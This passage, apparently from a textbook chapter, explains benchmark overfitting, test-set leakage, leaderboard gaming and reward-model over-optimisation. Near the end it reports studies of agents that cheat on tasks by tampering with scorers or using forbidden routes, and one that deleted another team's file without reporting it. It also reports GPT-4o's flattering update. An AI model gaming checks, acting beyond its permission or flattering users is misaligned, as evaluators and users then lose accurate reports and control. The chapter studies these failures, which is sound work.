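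The proved bound on the Ladder's error is of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which for 1,000 submissions and 1,000 items is 24 percentage points, before any constant factor. The practical case for the Ladder therefore rests on experiments. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin. Under a boosting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, its error stayed within what chance alone would produce. On 1,785 real entries from a contest to predict the quality of photographs, the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. That contest had seen little overfitting to begin with, so the result doesn't test whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, but it shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants.

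*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw in the Ladder that lets contestants overfit severely when the test set is small. Contestants can also open several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

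By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same few tests for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two of those tests using new images from the original sources and the original labelling instructions. They then ran old and new models on the rebuilt tests.

Every model did worse on the new tests than on the old ones. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Reuse of the old tests doesn't seem to explain the drop. If researchers had been fitting their models to those tests, recent models should have lost the most, but they didn't. The rankings hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues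 concluded that the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how harder images could lower every score without reordering the models. A classifier is more likely to label an image correctly the more its skill exceeds the image's difficulty. If image difficulty and the chance of a correct answer both follow normal curves, a harder test with the same spread of difficulty lowers every model's score by the same amount, once the scores are converted to positions on a normal curve. Subtracting 0.35 from the converted scores takes 82.9% to 72.6%, 78.3% to 66.7%, 56.5% to 42.6% and 35.1% to 23.2%. These results are all within 1.5 percentage points of the scores measured for those four models, which were 72.2%, 67.0%, 44.0% and 24.1%.

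The calculation also weakens the argument a little. A harder test lowers strong models' scores less than middling models' scores, so it tends to produce a slope above one by itself. Reuse could have added a point or two to the recent models' drop in score without visibly changing the slope.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder, despite the same procedure, because of how crowdworkers had checked whether each image matched its label. They built three versions of the new test, which differed in how many workers had to accept an image. Images in the original test had an average acceptance rate of 71%.

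| How they picked the new images | Average acceptance | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's acceptance rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images with at least 70% acceptance | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points across them. That is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom.

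In the top row, the scores fall even though the acceptance rates match. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this fall to the matching itself, and they explain it with coins. Suppose some coins always land heads and others are fair, and each is flipped ten times. Any fair coins that land heads every time will match the always-heads coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails. Recht and colleagues had about ten workers judge each image, so an image could also get a high acceptance rate by luck. The old images had already passed a filter, while the new candidates varied in quality, so a new candidate with a high acceptance rate was more likely to have been lucky.

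When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The explained part came from the same kind of luck that gave one guesser a score of 55%, except that here luck affected which images people chose. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the old test might have caused a constant drop across all models, which their comparison could not detect, but any such drop can now be no larger than the unexplained few points.

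Contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, give cleaner evidence because nobody has to rebuild a test set. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000, and found little or no sign of overfitting. Even among the leading entries, the effect was typically below one point.

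The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or a split that was not truly random. One used brain recordings from only seven people as its test data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and calls public leaderboards easy to overfit. However, its main evidence is a selection of the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores, which doesn't show how common such gaps are.

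### Why reuse did so little harm

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts unknowingly follow the same rule as the Ladder algorithm. If they check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore all other information in the scores, they learn very little about the test set.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that reusing a test set does less harm when the models tested are similar, because a model much like an earlier one adds little chance of a misleading score. Across all pairs of 66 ImageNet models, both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For a test of 50,000 images, the usual bound guarantees that all scores are within one percentage point of the true accuracy for up to about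 257,000 models. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of scores an attacker needs to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in a yes-or-no test, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000 classes. The paper's best attack on ImageNet gained about three points from 5,000 scores, even with help from a good existing model.

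This explanation is incomplete, because some of the Kaggle contests had only two classes, such as dogs and cats, and still showed little overfitting. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these factors. Each factor depends on how people happen to work, so a program that tries thousands of dissimilar models and uses every decimal of every score would lose the protection of the first two.

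A held-out score is less trustworthy when the test is small and many systems have been scored on it. ARC is a set of visual puzzles meant to measure how well a system copes with new problems. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 ARC's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 unrelated systems each had a 50% chance of solving each task, the best would score about 69% by luck. Real entries resemble each other, so luck must inflate the best score by less than this, but the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

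### Leaked questions

In the ImageNet and Kaggle studies, the models' builders had not trained on the test labels. The same can't be assumed for language models, because their training data include much of the public web. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), test items get into the training data when developers scrape the benchmark's files, scrape blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems, fine-tune on collections of questions and answers that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately add test items to raise the score. Removing exact matches leaves paraphrases in. New benchmarks don't stay clean for long, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), because people quickly copy them into other repositories and forums.

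Showing that a leak happened is much easier than measuring its effect on the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect directly, using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four choices, and the right one depends on an arbitrary fact that even a highly skilled model could not work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each language model, one with the facts for half the tasks and the other with the facts for the rest, so that every task could serve as its own control.

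Without the relevant fact in their training, the models scored 25%, the same as guessing. With it, they scored between 28% and 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged. When Singh also altered the names and structure of the data or the programming interface, 2.8 to 5.6 points remained. So developers cannot reliably clean a leaked benchmark by rephrasing it. We cannot infer from the experiment how inflated any published score is, because the training repeated each fact many times and skill could not help. On a real benchmark, a model may well have solved the leaked problem anyway.

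The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and the software's own tests determine whether the fixes work. *Why machines will still not rule the world* reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

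Leakage matters more when a check rejects correct solutions that differ from the reference, because a model that has memorised the reference then has an advantage over one that can solve the problem. On SWE-bench Pro, a successor built partly from private code, leading models scored about 23% at its release, while similar models scored more than 70% on the old test. Leakage cannot explain the whole difference, because the new problems were also longer and harder.

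### Choosing what to publish

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions that could leak. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

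The same arithmetic applies here as for the guessers, on a smaller scale. The best-rated of 27 equally good versions will, on average, have a rating two standard errors too high. If the standard error were ten points, the company would gain 20 points without having a better model. The versions do differ in quality, so private testing also finds the one that Arena voters actually like best, and that part of the gain would remain however many new votes were cast.

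Access to the Arena's data was uneven too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. When they trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of its comparisons on a test drawn from Arena prompts, compared with 23.5% when trained without Arena data. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. The paper's proposals include a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private versions.

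Llama 4 shows how far developers can go in tuning a model for voters. Lambert recounts that Meta announced its Maverick model in April 2025 with a rating of 1417, second on the Arena. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. Meta released a different model under the same name, which the Arena later ranked far lower before changing its rules.

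Voters write new prompts every day, so this version could not have memorised the test. It was better at winning votes, and a fresh sample of votes would have confirmed that. This is a target gap, in the sense used for the tutoring service.

### What a fresh test of the same kind misses

Even a large, secret, unused test estimates only how often a model is right on cases like those in the test. It doesn't show how the model gets its answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails under more demanding conditions.

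*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) reports an experiment with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Counting only answers that matched one or the other, people went by shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, did so 22% of the time. In ordinary photographs cats have both the shape and the fur of cats, so a network that goes by fur also gets new photographs of cats right. When the researchers repainted the images in the styles of random paintings, which destroys the texture but keeps the shapes, the right label was among the network's top five guesses for 16% of images, down from 93%.

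A related problem arises when the data do not show which model is right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A model with rates of 0.5 and 0.2 per day gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does one with rates of 0.4 and 0.1. Both models fit the early weeks equally well, and testing them on held-out data from those weeks would not show which is right. But the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 40%.

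They found the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet in exactly the same way, except for the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. On the ordinary test the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. An engineer choosing by the ordinary score would have no way of knowing which copy copes best with poor images. (The pixelation itself cost 56 points, though, so the choice of copy matters much less than the change in the images.)

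D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a model under the particular conditions its users will meet. However, the ordinary score is often informative about changed conditions too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on several kinds of changed data, including new image collections and satellite pictures from later years. Models with higher ordinary scores usually did better on the changed data, and the relationship was often close to a straight line, as it had been for the rebuilt ImageNet. There were exceptions, and Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which one score tends to fall as the other rises.

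These results can be reconciled. The straight line for ImageNet covers models whose ordinary scores range from 21% to 83%, and over a range that wide the ordinary score is a good guide. The 50 copies all have the same ordinary score, so that score cannot rank them. The line is also consistent with models differing mainly in a single kind of skill, as they do in Recht and colleagues' simple model. But when one network relies on texture and another on shape, which of them scores higher can depend on the test images.

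A stress test covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. Geirhos and colleagues raised the share of shape-based answers from 22% to 81% by training networks on the repainted images, but they knew what to change because they had already guessed what the shortcut was. If engineers use stress-test scores to choose between models, they also need fresh stress-test cases to measure how good the chosen model is.

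## What happens when a learned predictor is itself maximised?

A fresh test shows how well a predictor does on typical cases, but the tutoring service shows its pupils the draft that its predictor rated highest in a batch. Developers do much the same when they train a chatbot to score well with a reward model, and so do chemists who search for a molecule that a model predicts will act on a protein. Some of the top-rated options are good, and others are there because the predictor overrated them. Searching harder turns up more good options and more overrated ones.

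### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the simplest form of the problem. An analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, because choosing the highest estimate favours projects whose value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler suspected that such disappointments help make managers sceptical of analysis.

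Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that much. The curse weakens when the projects really differ. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. At three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best project 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07. The expected disappointment is therefore largest when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice loses the least value.

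Their remedy is the Bayesian shrinkage behind ridge regression. If true values vary around zero with variance τ², and an estimate has noise variance s², the analyst should multiply the estimate by τ²/(τ² + s²). When the noise is the same for every project, this lowers expectations without changing the ranking. When the noise differs between projects, shrinkage can change which one is chosen. With τ² = 1, an estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a better-studied project's estimate of 2, with a noise variance of 0.5, shrinks only to 1.33 and now ranks higher.

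The analyst has to know τ², but can often infer it from the estimates. If the estimates have a variance of 5 and noise accounts for 4 of that, the true values have a variance of about 1. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a similar paper of his, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used it.

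### Far from the training data

A learned predictor usually returns one number for each input, with no indication of how large its error might be. Errors tend to be larger for inputs that don't resemble the training data, and a search for the highest prediction favours inputs with large errors.

Suppose the tutoring service ranks 1,000 drafts, of which 990 resemble the explanations in the predictor's training data and 10 do not. All deserve exactly 3 stars. The predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 stars on the familiar drafts and 1 star on the unfamiliar ones. The highest prediction will be about 3.65 among the familiar drafts and about 4.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The service will pick an unfamiliar draft about 95% of the time, though only 1% of the drafts are unfamiliar.

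So far, pupils have lost nothing, because all the drafts are equally good. But unfamiliar explanations are often unfamiliar because something is wrong with them. If the unfamiliar drafts deserve only 2.5 stars, the service will still pick one about 74% of the time, and the drafts it shows will deserve 2.63 stars on average, compared with almost exactly 3 if it picked at random. With only ten drafts from the same source, it would pick an unfamiliar one about 2% of the time, and the loss would be negligible. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from the number of drafts it searches.

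Errors far from the data can also be systematic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer is better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, so a search finds answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. In other experiments of this kind, they saw trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

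### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure how far a search can go before it starts making answers worse, researchers need the true value of every answer it finds. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its rating served as the *gold score*, a trusted measure that the search itself never uses. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

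They then searched for answers that scored highly on the proxies. The answers came from a *policy*, here a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. One set of experiments used best-of-n, and the other used reinforcement learning to change the policy itself. In both, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fit the gold score. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the answers that come out of the search and those of the original policy:

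best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gain in gold score, in units of that score's standard deviation. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The first formula expands to αd − βd². The benefit, αd, grows with the square root of the KL divergence, while the damage, βd², grows with the divergence itself, so the damage eventually exceeds the benefit.

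With round values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gain is α²/(4β) = 1.25 and the divergence is d² = 6.25 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, so the peak is at an n of about 1,400.

| Drafts per question (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
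| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these coefficients, four drafts give more than half of the possible gain, and a hundred give 94% of it. The decline after the peak is slow because each extra nat requires almost three times as many drafts.

The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, and falls back to zero at about 148 nats. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. They tried alternatives without that defect, but these predicted less well at larger divergences.

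Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the search with n up to 60,000 and found that the formula had predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than its fit to the earlier results, because a curve with two free coefficients can fit many things.

Single questions don't follow such smooth curves. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten drafts, the proxy rated the correct answer, "A sponge", highest. With a hundred, its top-rated answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy gave this answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48. With 30,000 drafts, the proxy's top-rated answer described a pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model rated it 0.55, slightly above the sponge,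 so the gold model was only a rough stand-in for a person who knows the riddle.

### What makes the peak higher

Larger proxies made the search safer because β fell smoothly as proxy size increased, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. A small drop in β has a large effect. In the worked example, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.16 raises the peak gain from 1.25 to 1.56 and moves the peak from about 1,400 drafts to about 47,000.

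More training data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting which of two answers the gold model would score higher. Above that number, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to a search, whatever their sizes, but they found only weak evidence for this. If this holds, an ordinary held-out test would be more informative about over-optimisation than one might expect.

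The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the search, but both gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. This is surprising because one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was strong by current standards.

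The two search methods are hard to compare by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage, so a limit of 10 nats has a different effect on each method. Some of reinforcement learning's changes to the policy presumably had no effect on either score. For example, a policy that starts spelling "colour" without the "u" has diverged from the original, but its answers are no better or worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a penalty on KL divergence during training didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence.

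Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to two kinds of error. Proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, with a slope greater than α. The researchers attribute this gap to the optimiser's curse, where part of each proxy gain is just noise. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. This reading is plausible, since independent normal noise could not have made the gold score fall, though noise with more extreme errors might have. The experiments didn't separate the two causes directly.

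### How much search the data can support

A developer with 10,000 comparisons should presumably search to a different depth from one with a million, but the results for training data were too untidy for the formulas to give the difference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive an answer from a simple model and then test it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026).

In this model, every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K nats. Only a fraction p of answers are relevant to any given prompt. Two separate limits apply to the average gain.

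The KL budget sets the first limit. By a standard inequality, moving K nats away from a policy chosen independently of the scores can raise the average score by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This also explains why the square root of the divergence was a natural scale for Gao and colleagues to use.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer. So the best a search can do is to find the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm. Together, the limits are

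gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Suppose 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt. The data then limit the gain to 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a dataset that comes close to the limit. Its M comparisons completely rank about √(2M) answers, or 774 if M is 300,000. For large budgets and datasets, a search using this ranking achieves at least about 1/√2 of the maximum gain.

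Their rule is to let the KL budget grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, where K is about ln n − 1, n should therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. With p at 1%, 600 comparisons would justify choosing from about 16 drafts, and 300,000 from about 8,000. However, p is a simplification, and its value can't be looked up for a real dataset. A developer who doubles the data can use the rule to justify doubling n, but not to choose the initial n.

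To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and the smallest, which covered two prompts, had 600. They then ran best-of-n with each trained proxy on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score.

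For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve a + b√(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on √M accounted for 80.3% and a straight line in M for 57.1%. Aouad and colleagues then replaced the clean labels with noisy ones, reversing about a third of the verdicts. The fits still accounted for 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised version of reinforcement learning.

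However, a plain logarithm, a + b ln M, fit almost as well as the square-root form. It accounted for 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy with clean labels and did slightly better with noisy ones. The square-root form fit better by a small but statistically significant margin for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Such a close result is unsurprising because ln M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range. If we make the two curves agree at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The difference would be larger beyond that range. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the earlier rise under the square-root form and 74% under the plain logarithm.

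The experiments firmly establish that the returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but they provide weaker evidence for the square root. The theory also predicts only the height of the peak. It assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, in which case searching too far wastes effort but doesn't lower the gold score. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that use the comparisons less well.

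The two studies differ on small datasets. Aouad and colleagues fitted one smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards and saw no sign of a threshold at 2,000. Gao and colleagues found the threshold at about the same point for small and large proxies, though they noted that this contradicted some other internal findings and might be specific to their set-up. Neither study used human raters, so neither could measure a target gap.

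### Molecules that please one model

Chemists met the same problem when they began to use learned predictors to search for drugs. A program proposes molecules, a model predicts whether each will act on a chosen protein, and the program modifies the best ones and repeats the process. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) tested whether a second model would also predict that the best molecules from such a search were active.

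The researchers split the data for each of three proteins in half. On the first half, they trained the model that would guide the search. They also trained two control models that the search never used, one on the same half with different random numbers and one on the other half. All three were random forests, which scored a molecule by the share of decision trees that classified it as active. The models were about equally accurate, so chemists would normally have treated them as interchangeable.

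During the search, the optimised score climbed steadily, while the control scores rose much less and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one particular model or of the molecules it had trained on. They suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. However, a control model needs molecules that could have improved the main one.

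*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) replied that the predictors were at fault. The datasets contained only 667 to 842 molecules each. For one protein, EGFR, just 40 of the 842 were active, so each model learned from about 20 positive examples. Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training, expanded it with close chemical variants, and compared the models' scores on these ordinary molecules.

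The models disagreed even on ordinary molecules. For EGFR, those that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the first model scored below 0.2 with the control model, which was trained on the other half of the data. A search that stayed among ordinary molecules would therefore also have produced a large gap. For every optimised score reached during the searches, Langevin and colleagues calculated the range of control scores to expect from this disagreement alone, and the actual control scores never fell below it.

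They then repeated the searches on two tasks for which the models did agree. One used a different dataset, split so that each half contained closely matched molecules. The other used one of the original datasets, but with 200 trees instead of 100 and at least three molecules required in each final branch of a tree, which is a form of regularisation. In both cases the control scores now stayed close to the optimised score.

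This is good evidence that noisy predictors caused much of the original gap. It fits the optimiser's curse, which arises from choosing the highest score, even when none of the molecules are strange. But Langevin and colleagues also started their searches from the molecules they had set aside, whereas Renz and colleagues started from a general chemical database. The second experiment therefore changed two things at once, and starting closer to the training data may account for part of the improvement. Langevin and colleagues say they have not ruled out exploitation.

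Agreement between models didn't guarantee useful chemistry either. Even on the improved tasks, one search method produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds, which chemists wouldn't consider as drugs. All the models had learned from the same kind of ordinary molecules, so they could all be wrong about these strange ones in the same way. A control model trained on similar data can detect only the errors it doesn't share with the predictor being maximised. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a later review, still lists the exploitation of scoring functions among the field's main risks.

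### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 exposed a very large number of users to over-optimisation. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the training went wrong. OpenAI trains its chatbots using several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added the thumbs-up signal and changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

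A small change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point less than a frank one on the main signal and two points more on predicted thumbs-up. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs-up signal 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. If the thumbs-up weight rises to 0.6, it scores 0.2 points higher. The signals are as accurate as before, but training now favours flattery in every case like this one.

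More ratings would not have solved this. Users in the trial did like the new model, so the thumbs-up signal may have predicted their ratings perfectly well. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". By that account, the failure was largely a target gap, unlike the failure in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the proxy approximated its gold standard poorly. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up signal's contribution is unknown.

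OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust the favourable metrics over its expert testers' doubts. It then began adding tests for flattery to its release process and said that behavioural problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

### Agents that cheat

In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and editing files, can now do so. An agent told to make a program pass its tests can either fix the program or alter the tests. If its training rewarded passing tests and nobody checked how the agent passed them, both methods would have earned the same reward.

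The security company Gray Swan began publishing regular measurements of such behaviour in December 2026, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

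The table gives the average share of runs in which agents cheated, for eight of the 20 models tested. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
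| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best models hardly cheat in these scenarios, so training agents on scores evidently does not have to produce frequent cheating. Google's three models in the table have cheating rates ranging from 8% to nearly 63%, so the details of a model's training seem to matter at least as much as who trained it. However, a low rate is specific to this test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but developers could train against the types of cheating it describes, and agents might still cheat in ways that no scenario covers.

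Results varied less in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each run 475 times on hacking exercises that required finding hidden strings of text by a permitted route. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 14.1% of its runs, and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the models and tasks differed and hacking exercises encourage agents to look for ways around obstacles.

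AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model intends to deceive anyone. One of its concerns is that an agent gets the same score whether it solves the problem or finds the answer by a forbidden route, so evaluators who look only at scores will overestimate what the model can do.

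## When does more optimisation do harm?

In the best-of-n example of the last section, searching through 60,000 drafts instead of 1,400 lowered the gain in gold score from 1.25 to 1.16. The extra search did harm compared with stopping earlier, but it still beat picking a draft at random. Whether optimisation does harm therefore depends on the comparison. With more optimisation, performance on the real aim may keep improving, but more slowly than the proxy score. It may also rise and then fall back to where it began, which wastes the effort, or fall below that point, which leaves people worse off than with no optimisation.

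### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant, whose term "over-optimisation" opened this subject, distinguish four mechanisms, and the tutoring service could run into all of them.

*Regressional* failure is another name for the optimiser's curse. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest mechanism to overcome, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimate, while Manheim and Garrabrant say it is unavoidable. These views are compatible because shrinkage corrects the estimate of the chosen draft's quality but can't reveal which draft was really the best.

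In *extremal* failure, the search goes beyond the range where the proxy followed the aim. Suppose that x worked examples change an explanation's true rating by 0.1x − 0.01x² stars, and that the predictor's training data contain only explanations with no examples or two. Two examples add 0.16 stars, so a straight line fitted to the data rises by 0.08 stars per example. If a search then finds a draft with fifteen examples, the line predicts a gain of 1.2 stars, but the true rating falls by 0.75. Here the model was too simple for the new range. Sometimes the process itself changes at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

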